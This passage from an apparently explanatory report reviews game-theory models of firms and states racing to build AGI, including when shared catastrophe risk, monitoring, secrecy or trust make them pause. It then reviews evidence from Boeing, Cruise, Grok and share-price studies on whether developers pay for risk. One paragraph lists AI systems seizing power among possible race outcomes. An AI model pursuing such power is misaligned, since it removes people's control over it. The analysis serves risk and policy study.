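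Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, when there are few competitors, extra resources may let them work on speed and safety together. In that case, a government that cut every firm's computing power could delay AGI but make it less safe.

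### How the size of the catastrophe can stop mattering

A larger potential loss makes a single firm more cautious, so we might expect it to slow a race as well. Tan argues that it can have no effect at all. In that model, the first of two players to deploy AGI takes the whole prize. Using this report's letters, and writing I for the cost of deploying, the payoffs are

leader: (1 − q)B − qL − I

follower: −qL

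The follower loses L in a catastrophe even though it didn't deploy anything. A player prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The term −qL appears in both, so it cancels, and the condition becomes

(1 − q)B > I

The loss from a catastrophe no longer affects the decision. If q is 5%, I is 2 and L is 100, a player will race for any prize above 2.1, but leading has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 7.4. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". With a prize of 5, for instance, leading is worth −2.25 and following −5, so each player tries to lead.

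A worse catastrophe widens this range. If L is 1,000, the players still race for any prize above 2.1, but leading is worth nothing unless the prize exceeds 54.7. The greater loss does not make them race harder, but it does make more of their races irrational for the two of them together.

The exception is a player that thinks its rival is less safe. That player has an extra reason to hurry, worth L times the difference between the two risks. If the rival's system has a 5% risk and the player's own has a 4% risk, that reason is worth 1 when L is 100 and 10 when L is 1,000.

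The cancellation depends on the rival deploying even if the player waits, because only then is the follower's payoff −qL. Tan justifies this by assuming that the race is already under way, so a player can take its rival's acceleration for granted.

In the two-firm game, if the rival goes ahead, going ahead is worth 3.8 more than waiting, whether the size of the catastrophe, L, is 20, 100 or 1,000. If the rival waits, going ahead is worth 2.5 more than waiting when L is 20, but 1.5 less when L is 100. The size of the catastrophe therefore still matters to a firm that thinks its rival might wait.

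The cancellation also requires that the firm's own system add no danger. Suppose each firm's system brings a separate 5% risk and L is 100. If both go ahead, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 90.25%, and each firm gets 0.9025 × 5 − 0.0975 × 100 = −5.24. A firm that waits while its rival goes ahead gets −4.05, so waiting is now better. Two companies with very similar systems may be close to Tan's case, but if a firm's system could fail in its own way, the firm is wrong to treat it as harmless on the grounds that "someone else will build it anyway".

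Tan proposes two ways to restore caution. The leader alone could be required to post money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, or the winner could be required to share the prize with the follower. Giving the follower half would remove the advantage of leading. With q at 5%, L at 100 and I at 2, giving the follower about 42% would be enough to make the players wait until deployment was worthwhile for both combined.

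Monitoring would help for a while, because a leader that could confirm its rival was years behind could take the time to test its system properly. But a laggard that saw the leader about to finish might deploy an unsafe system first, to avoid losing everything. Armstrong and colleagues found the same danger in public information. Prize-sharing would reduce it by giving the laggard something to lose.

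Firms can also respond to danger by waiting for somebody else to test the technology. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose between releasing a system now and testing it privately for another period. A firm that releases early wins a larger share of the market and pays for only part of any harm. When the risk that the system is unsafe is fairly low, these incentives can make both firms release too early. At a higher risk, each may prefer to wait while the other experiments on the public, and then learn from the result. At a still higher risk, neither releases early.

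Premature release is more likely when the two firms' technologies are similar. If one firm's system is safe, the other's probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to face a successful competitor with a head start. Choi and colleagues assume, however, that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and prevent further harm. Nobody can learn from a rival's release if it causes an irreversible catastrophe.

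### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. By its estimates, three racing labs would finish this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set one research speed for all three to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

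Each lab in the model uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. Because total computing power doubles every six months, halving the share used for capability research from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22.

Delay lets safety researchers learn more before each stronger model arrives, and a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. But it also means the labs spend longer using models that are already dangerous. Gan uses "value of a month" to mean the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, where cumulative hazard is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period.

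Suppose that the cumulative hazard would fall by 0.03 if all three labs waited one more month. At a discount rate of 3% a year, getting the benefits a month later reduces their value by 0.25%. Under a common rule for all three labs, the delay is worthwhile because the full 3% reduction in hazard outweighs that loss.

A single lab that delays alone fares much worse. Its delay provides only a third of the hazard reduction, or 1%. It loses 0.25% because the benefits arrive later, and about another 2.5% because falling a month behind its rivals makes it less likely to win the prize. It would give up about 2.75% to gain 1%, so it refuses to delay.

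With N labs, a lab accepts another month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where the letters have these meanings:

- V is the value of a month.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%.
- κ is the strength of the contest, 0.075. Each month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5.
- π is the winner's prize as a share of what the industry is worth at the end, 50%.

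For three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A common rule requires only that V be at least r, or 0.25%, so the lab's hurdle is 33 times as high. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the lab's hurdle. What Gan calls the hazard externality adds 0.50, because each lab counts only its own third of the benefit from slowing down. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5.

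### The contest's share of the blame

The hurdles show why labs race, but not how much of the danger each cause creates. To find out, Gan removes the causes one at a time:

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest, but each lab counts a third of its hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
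| Contest remains, but each lab counts all its own hazard | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the risk. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or about 91%. But removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then eliminates only 27 points, or 39% of the 69. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the added risk.

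The order matters so much because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates is three times as willing to take risks for any private reward, including the prize. Neither cause alone would make labs put close to half of their computing power into capability research, so the 91% figure is misleading on its own and the average is a fairer summary.

Gan chooses the contest's strength, κ, rather than measuring it. Gan assumes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and sets κ so that the model produces this result. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points needed, so the contest has to supply the rest. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs behaved this way and the model contained every reason for it, but it can't establish that competition is the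 real reason.

Overconfidence could produce the same behaviour. Because the labs in the model know the hazard, any racing that really comes from misjudging it is attributed to the contest. If every lab believed the risk at full speed was 10%, the value of a month at a 50% research share would be only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% hurdle that exists without any contest. The labs would then put more than half of their computing power into research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize. The surveys that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10% among AI researchers, although they did not ask about a full-speed takeoff in particular.

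The 75% risk is also an input, as are the 18 months. Both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which presented them as its own judgments. Gan therefore repeats the calculation with a risk of 25%:

| | Full-speed risk 75% | Full-speed risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| A racing lab's hurdle, compared with the common rule's | 33 times | 6.9 times |
| Contest's share of the extra risk, removed first | 91% | 69% |
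| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

Racing is still much more dangerous than a common rule at 25%, but the contest is no longer the larger cause on average. No value of κ reproduces the assumed 50% research share if the full-speed risk is below about 12% or the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months.

The direction of the main result is more reliable than its size. Labs that compete for a prize and share the danger will go faster than they would under a rule that maximised their joint payoff, provided that extra time makes development safer. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only prolong the labs' exposure to dangerous models, and even that rule would not slow them down.

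The 69 months should not be taken as a forecast or as the ideal speed for society. Under the common rule, labs put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, nearly stopping it. The calculation leaves out what customers would lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months would lower the risk only to 47%.

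Gan's labs also pick one research share and keep it, so they can't respond as the danger changes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms change speed, and finds that two evenly matched firms pause when they are only slightly beyond what is safe but race when they are far beyond it.

### What one lab can do

In this model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk, but not by very much. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about firms that can convincingly commit to caution, because their competitors should slow down in response. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what every surviving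 lab gets, a little restraint by one lab can make the others speed up.

Spending more on safety has a similar weakness. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs would feel able to go faster and would put 75% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed, to leave the race unchanged.

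In Gan's model, the risk also depends on the number of labs. Two racing labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% risk, while four would put in the maximum of 95% and face an 81% risk. This contradicts Polborn's finding that two rivals are the worst case. Polborn assumes that the most reckless player alone determines the risk, so that player bears the full effect of going further, whereas Gan assumes that each lab creates only part of the total hazard, and that this part shrinks as labs are added. Regulators deciding whether a merger between AI companies would improve safety would first need to know which assumption is more accurate.

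Publishing everything would work better than restraint by a single lab. If all the labs shared their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so moving faster wouldn't help any of them win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab, so each would have to weigh the whole danger its research created against the whole benefit. In the model, this slows the labs to the same pace as a common rule would. Real companies would probably publish late and keep their best findings to themselves, which would restore some of the competition. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings.

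## The view that a large enough danger stops the race

The two firms in the last section raced partly because neither could lose more than 20. Suppose instead that each would bear the full loss of 100, with everything else the same.

| What the firm gets | The rival waits | The rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The firm waits | 6 | −4.05 |
| The firm goes ahead | 4.5 | −0.25 |

A firm now does best to copy its rival. If the rival waits, waiting is worth 6 and going ahead only 4.5. If the rival goes ahead, the firm faces the danger anyway, and going ahead is worth −0.25 while waiting is worth −4.05. There are two equilibria, one where both firms wait and one where both race, and both firms prefer the first. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because a firm goes ahead only if it fears that its rival will.

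How much trust does a firm need? If it thinks the rival will wait with probability t, it should wait when

6t − 4.05(1 − t) > 4.5t − 0.25(1 − t)

which means that t has to be above 3.8/5.3, or about 72%. With a loss of 200 instead of 100, the firm needs only 37%, and with a loss of 1,000 less than 8%. A firm that is certain its rival will go ahead still joins in, however large the loss. But the greater the danger, the less trust it takes to stop.

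The last section showed that a firm shouldn't join a rival in racing if each system brings a separate 5% risk. A separate risk of about 3.8% from the firm's own system is already enough for the firm to hold back without trusting its rival to do the same.

### The case that racing doesn't pay

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in no one's interest, including the likely winner's. It is mainly about governments. Supporters of racing expect the first country to control AGI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to dominate everyone else. On that view, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. The outcome is worth 3 to each country if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

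Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs leave out most of the danger. A race could end in several kinds of disaster. AI systems might seize power, or the people who control them might. A country might start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first. Rapid change might break institutions that people depend on, or people might gradually hand over control to systems that each do as they are told. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the rest. If each of the five had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

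They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. If racing alone is worth less than 3, because it is more dangerous or less rewarding than its supporters think, the game becomes a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the same argument about a race between states to build superintelligence.

Repeated dealings can have a similar effect. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that players who meet many times can reward cooperation and retaliate against cheating, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a trust dilemma. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development has a higher payoff in every round, but two players who always develop safely do better overall once the accumulated risk passes about 13%.

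Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a country might be right to race if it were certain that its opponent would. They find such certainty implausible, partly because a country's own behaviour affects its opponent's. They disagree with Tan, whose argument that a shared catastrophe can't restrain anyone assumes the race is already under way. Their doubt seems more reasonable about governments than about AI companies, which already compete to release better models.

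Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be. Each of two states either races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system fully safe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C. When the winner takes everything and the states are evenly matched, the formulas for one of the paper's cases give these results:

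- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both racing and both pausing are equilibria.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Now suppose the contest is unequal, and one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. That state pauses, whatever its rival does, once C is above about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, since cutting corners gives it a chance to overtake a careful leader. Between those values, only the stronger state pauses, so a large lead can make the leader safer without ending the race.

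### Two firms that can see each other stop

In these games, each player chooses without seeing what the other has done. Fudenberg and Koh instead study firms that can respond to each other. Two firms improve their technology at the same steady rate, and each decides when to stop permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves. A catastrophe would end both firms' profits forever. The risk of catastrophe depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. A firm that stops can still sell what it has already built, although a rival that continues may take its customers.

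A firm stops when the hazard is higher than the percentage by which further progress would raise its future profits each year.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race must end between two points. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never got beyond the starting point. Competition in their model never weakens the incentive to continue, so two firms go at least that far.

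The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology would stay at its current level. This belief is too optimistic in a real race, because the rival is also improving. So a danger great enough to stop even a firm with this belief is great enough to stop the race.

Suppose both firms have reached the upper limit and one stops, which the other sees at once. Its rival's technology now really is frozen, and continuing still isn't worth the danger, so it stops too. The first firm can predict this response, so it knows it can end the danger just by stopping. The same reasoning would solve the trust problem in the two-firm game. If one firm visibly and permanently chose to wait, its rival would get 6 for waiting and 4.5 for not waiting, so it would also wait.

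The upper limit may still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market, and the upper limit is

T = ln[(β + γ/2)/h] / k

where the letters have these meanings:

- β is how fast a firm's progress raises the value of what it sells, 0.3 a year.
- γ is how strongly a lead over the rival raises its market share, here 1.
- h is the hazard at the start, 0.2 a year.
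- k is how fast the hazard grows, 0.4 a year.

The term γ/2 is the extra reward for taking customers from an evenly matched rival. The formula gives T = ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4, or about 3.5 years, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms continue that long. The chance of a catastrophe by then is 78%. The monopolist would stop after 1.9 years, when the chance is 44%. As these illustrative values show, a race can have a definite end and still be likely to kill everyone before reaching it.

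The limit also depends on the danger disappearing when development stops. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard stay at the level it has reached. Stopping then protects a firm only from further increases, so the firm has less reason to stop. With the numbers above, stopping an evenly matched race is never worth more than 0.4 a year, while continuing against a frozen rival is worth 0.8, so their proof no longer sets an upper limit. A company that stopped training new models but kept using a dangerous one would be in a similar position.

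### News that arrives late

When a firm stops racing, its rival may not find out right away. Until it does, the rival keeps racing, which takes customers from the firm that stopped and prolongs the danger. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until a catastrophe happens.

If news travels quickly enough, and profits and hazard meet some further conditions, every race eventually stops. But each firm would still rather stop second, so each may wait a while for the other to stop, and they may go past the upper limit. The expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the average delay in news gets shorter.

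In another example, the hazard is constant at 1 a year, so a catastrophe would take a year to arrive on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25% a year, and the firm discounts future profits at 10% a year. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the speed of detection is no more than

(0.1 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15 per year

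When the danger is this large, delay alone would justify racing only if a firm took at least 15 years on average to notice that its rival had stopped, so it is a fairly weak reason to race.

### Rivals that might never stop

Doubt about a rival's character does much more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever its rival does. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

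| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They race forever in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | They may stop immediately or race forever |
| Above 17% | They are unlikely to race forever, and may stop immediately |

In the low-trust region, a firm that stops will probably fall behind a rival that continues. In the middle region, the firms are willing to stop together on an agreed date, but neither will stop first. In the high-trust region, stopping first is a good enough gamble that two rational firms can't both plan to race forever with high probability. For example, if each firm has a 50% chance of being rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

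That 4% covers only pairs of rational firms. If each firm has a 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one will never stop, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain. To bring this chance below 10%, each firm would have to be about 95% likely to be rational. In this model, "high trust" means that rational firms will cooperate, but the world can still be far from safe.

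The trust thresholds are low because the danger is enormous. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, rational firms would race forever in every equilibrium unless each thought the other at least 38% likely to be rational. As in the simple two-firm game, firms can stop with less trust when the danger is greater.

Faster detection of whether a firm has stopped has two opposite effects. It helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until its rival has definitely stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops.

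Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, the firms can stop together on an agreed date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would mean racing in great danger for too long. If detection takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, the temptation to wait for proof ruins the agreement, and they race forever in every equilibrium. Below seven months, a rational rival would respond so quickly that stopping first is worthwhile. Improving monitoring could therefore ruin an agreement to stop before detection becomes fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile. If each firm thinks the chance that the other is rational is below about 5%, even instant detection won't stop the race.

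### Letting the rival take the first risk

The firms that Choi and colleagues study may release a system too early in order to get ahead of a rival, or hold it back to learn from the rival's release. Their formulas show how large the risk must be to stop an early release.

Take a loss ten times as large as the gain, as in the base case. Suppose that the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and that a period of testing would reveal which. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps 90% of the market after its rival enters. Giving both periods equal weight, the formulas imply:

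| Chance that the systems are unsafe | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9.1% | Both release immediately, which also maximises their joint profit |
| 9.1% to 12.3% | Both release immediately, although both would earn more by testing |
| 12.3% to 15.3% | Both release immediately or both test, depending on what each expects |
| Above 15.3% | Both test first |

Without the early firm's advantage, both firms would start testing once the risk passed 9.1%. The advantage adds a range of risks at which competition makes them release too early.

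Choi and colleagues attribute the range from 12.3% to 15.3% to the fear of missing out. A firm that releases alone bears the whole first-period loss if the system is unsafe, but two firms that release together share the market and the loss, so joining a rival is more attractive than going first. If the risk is 14% and a safe system earns a monopolist 10 per period, each firm expects 4.3 if both test and 1.6 if both release. Both firms would prefer that they both test, but neither wants to test alone.

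When tests are less reliable, a firm gains more by learning from its rival's release. Suppose testing catches only 70% of unsafe systems and the risk is 16%. Each firm would earn slightly more if both released immediately, but each waits for the other to find out whether the technology is safe.

Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but entry is too low only by the measure of the firms' profits. When the possible harm to society is very large and both periods matter about equally, they find society does best if neither firm releases early. Free-riding on a rival's experiments can delay a dangerous release, unlike free-riding on its caution, which is bad for safety.

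### Firms that can start again

The upper limit in Fudenberg and Koh's first model depends on the assumption that a company that stops never restarts. They defend this assumption by noting that the company may lose the staff and equipment it would need to restart. But a company that pauses for a month would probably keep both, so a rival might reasonably doubt that the pause will last.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models firms that can pause and restart whenever they like. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and there is danger only while the more advanced firm is ahead of it. Firms can avoid the danger by pacing, which means improving their systems no faster than safety research advances.

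Suppose that a firm at full speed raises its own profits by 50% a year and lowers its rival's by 45%, and that a firm that keeps pace with safety research moves at half that speed, which halves both effects. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 5% a year, because most of one firm's gain is the other's loss. If both pace, profits grow by 2.5%. Compared with both pacing, racing together adds only 2.5 percentage points to each firm's annual growth, but a firm that races while its rival paces adds 25 points to its own.

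Take a hazard that is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety research. The two gains from racing then mark the boundaries:

- If the hazard is below 2.5% a year, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't sustain pacing.
- If it is between 2.5% and 25%, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above 25%, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing at full speed in all circumstances no longer is.

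If safety research moved at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, these boundaries would fall to 1% and 10%. The firms would then lose less growth by pacing, so a smaller danger would justify it.

Letting firms restart weakens the earlier result. In the middle range, a race can continue even though both firms see everything and would prefer to pace, because a leader that slows down can't be sure its rival will do the same after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing, but that loss is enough to make it race.

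But the ability to restart also lets each firm punish cheating. Both can agree to pace and threaten to race forever if either speeds up. In the middle range, this threat is credible, and it can sustain pacing whenever both firms would rather pace together than race together. If stopping were permanent, a firm that had stopped couldn't respond, so it couldn't make this threat.

### Progress that rivals can't see

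A threat to punish cheating works only if rivals discover the cheating in time. A company could appear to be pacing while it builds a secret lead with models it uses only internally. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay between building and deploying a model makes this kind of cheating more tempting.

With the same growth rates as before, safety research at half of full speed and a discount rate of 10% a year, the paper's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

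| Hazard when ahead of safety research | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 3% a year | 3.5 months |
| 5% a year | 16 months |
| 10% a year | 3.8 years |
| 25% a year or more | Pacing survives any delay |

A few months of secrecy can end pacing when the danger is only just large enough to justify it. Secrecy matters much less if the danger is very large, because a firm that cheats mainly endangers itself. But racing remains an equilibrium no matter how long secrecy lasts, so even complete openness wouldn't guarantee that firms pace.

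These delays may be overestimates for AI. In the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. But a real company could use the system to speed up its own research, which would make cheating more rewarding, and the system could cause a catastrophe without being publicly released.

### Rivals that see less danger

All these results assume that the firms agree about the danger. If one firm underestimates it, that mistake can make both race. Suppose the true risk in the two-firm game is 5%, each firm would lose 100 in a disaster, and one firm wrongly thinks the risk is 2%. Like the overconfident firm in the first section, it values going ahead alone at 7.8, so it goes ahead even if it is certain its rival will wait. The better-informed firm can predict this, so it goes ahead too, because it expects to lose 0.25 by doing so and 4.05 by waiting.

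A rational firm can behave like Fudenberg and Koh's crazy type if it underestimates the danger. In their example with a constant hazard of 1 a year, a firm that thought the hazard was below 0.5 would continue even after its rival had stopped. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this firm from one that didn't care about the danger.

A larger loss can make up for some disagreement about the risk. If each firm would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the firm that puts the risk at 2% would wait if it expected its rival to wait, because it would accept no risk above about 0.4%. But no loss is large enough to stop a firm that thinks the risk is zero.

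Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs out of their model and name this as a limitation. They argue that states respond to the danger they perceive, and they cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that this perception is growing. That evidence makes restraint more plausible, but a race between two developers depends on what they believe, and the less worried one can keep it going. Monitoring wouldn't solve this, because an optimistic firm has no reason to hide that it is going ahead. The more worried firm would have to convince it that the danger is real.

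## Evidence: do customers, investors, insurers and courts make developers pay for risk?

In the last two sections, whether a firm raced or waited depended largely on L, the developer's own loss, which the examples set at 20, 100 or 1,000. Nobody has measured L for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. But other industries have sold products that killed people, and AI companies have had scandals, lawsuits and break-ins. Those cases can at least show who makes a company pay, and for what.

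### Seat belts, a grounded aircraft and a robotaxi

In the mid-1950s Ford offered optional seat belts and focused much of its advertising for the 1956 models on safety. People usually report that 2% of buyers ordered belts, though others put the figure at about one in seven. Either way, most customers turned down cheap protection for themselves and their families. Ford also lost ground to Chevrolet that year, and people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell, although Chevrolet's cars had other attractions.

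The US government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, but in 1983 only about one driver in seven wore one. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear them. Other states followed, and about nine in ten people in front seats now do. The market worked poorly even for the easiest kind of safety, where the buyer is also the person at risk and can see exactly what the money buys. Tastes do change, and car makers now advertise their crash-test scores. Still, people who wouldn't pay for their own seat belts are unlikely to pay much to protect strangers from an AI system.

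Boeing's 737 MAX is much stronger evidence that selling a dangerous product is expensive. After crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the model, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost at $18.6 billion and reported its first annual loss in more than two decades.

At the time, the US Department of Transportation valued a life at about $11 million when assessing safety rules. At that value, the 346 deaths in the two crashes come to $3.8 billion, so Boeing's bill was nearly five times as large. Most of it was compensation for airlines and the cost of disrupted production. The company's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department set aside $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families, or about $1.4 million per victim. Families also received private settlements. A developer's loss can therefore exceed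 the harm to the people its product kills, if the developer has powerful customers and a regulator can take the product out of service.

Boeing's penalty was huge, but it came too late to prevent the second crash. Its shares recovered after the first crash and reached a record high nine days before the second. Between the crashes, government engineers estimated that, without a fix, the design might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but investors didn't learn of that estimate until the end of 2019. Airlines later returned to Boeing, which delivered almost 400 aircraft of the 737 family in 2023.

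Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its business after an accident that killed nobody. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after putting more than $10 billion into Cruise.

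Waymo, Cruise's more cautious competitor, was giving over 250,000 paid rides a week by the following April. The accident wasn't the only reason for the difference, since General Motors also cited the time and money it would need to compete. But losing its permits cost Cruise far more than paying the person it injured.

Little of the punishment came from customers in either case, because airlines could not fly the MAX and passengers could not hire a Cruise car, whatever they thought of the risk. A company does not need a comparable permit to release a chatbot in the United States, so an AI developer's customers would have to decide for themselves to stop using its products.

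### After an AI scandal

So far, customers, investors, insurers and courts have mostly not penalised developers for risk. In July 2025, within a week of Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, xAI won a Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received. WIRED reported that the General Services Administration, which buys products for federal agencies, had dropped Grok from a planned deal because of the posts. About two months later, in September, the agency agreed to offer Grok across the government for 42 cents per organisation.

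A more serious scandal followed around the start of 2026, when users got Grok to produce sexual images of real people, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, British and European regulators opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. In the same month, xAI announced it had raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had sought. Investors had probably committed most of that money before the outcry peaked, so the timing doesn't prove they were indifferent. SpaceX then bought xAI and raised about $75 billion from public investors in June, though those investors were also paying for rockets and satellites.

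ChatGPT also kept gaining users after a lawsuit over its safety. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. It reported 700 million weekly users in August and 800 million in October. The lawsuit may have slowed growth, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

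The biggest immediate penalty for a chatbot's mistake followed a harmless error. In February 2023, Google published an advertisement in which its new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer about a space telescope. Its parent company, Alphabet, then saw its shares fall by almost 8% in a day, losing about $100 billion in value. Investors were presumably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. A reaction like that gives a company reason to move faster, as well as to check its advertisements.

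### What share prices can measure

Anecdotes like these leave out what would have happened anyway. Economists try to correct for this with an event study, which compares a company's share price after some event with the price they would otherwise have expected. The difference on a given day is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b are estimated from the share's returns before the event. If a share usually moves one and a half times as much as the market (b = 1.5, a = 0), and it falls 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −2% − 1.5% = −3.5%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns on the days around the event.

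In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) applied the method to five American firms that had suffered AI incidents. The firms lost an average of 21.04% in the short term, and the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. The affected firms also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than firms without incidents.

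The prospect of losing a fifth of its value would strongly deter a company, but five firms are too few to show that losses this large are typical. Four losses of 5% and one of 85% would give almost the same average, and a bank that loses 85% of its value usually has other problems too. The comparison with unaffected firms has a similar weakness, since struggling firms may be more likely to have incidents. The results also may not apply to companies that build AI, because the firms studied are users of AI whose customers can move their money the same day.

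Research on cyber incidents draws on far more cases. In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) narrowed 106,248 news headlines about cybercrime down to incidents at 119 North American listed firms between 2012 and 2022, then measured stock returns over three days around each report. The average loss was 0.89%, and a newer version of the study, *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues), gives the same figure. The losses totaled $277 billion over the period, with a median of $123 million per incident for US-listed firms.

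By the usual test this average looked highly significant, meaning that it was unlikely to be chance. The significance vanished once the researchers allowed for two problems. Share prices become more volatile around an incident, and the shares of similar companies tend to move together, so a hundred incidents contain less information than a hundred independent ones would. With n incidents and an average correlation of ρ between their returns, the true margin of error is larger than the naive one by a factor of

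√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 incidents and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the true standard error is about 2.4 (√5.95) times the one calculated by treating the incidents as independent. A result that seemed to be three standard errors from zero would be about 1.2 away, below the two or so that researchers usually require.

Cyber incidents may still cost firms money, since the best estimate is a loss of 0.89%, though it is very uncertain. Data breaches cost firms 1.3% on average, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at health companies cost 5.2%, or $1.2 billion. The researchers found no significant effect from ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. Data breaches may stand out because they have identifiable victims, whom the firm often has to notify and who can then sue.

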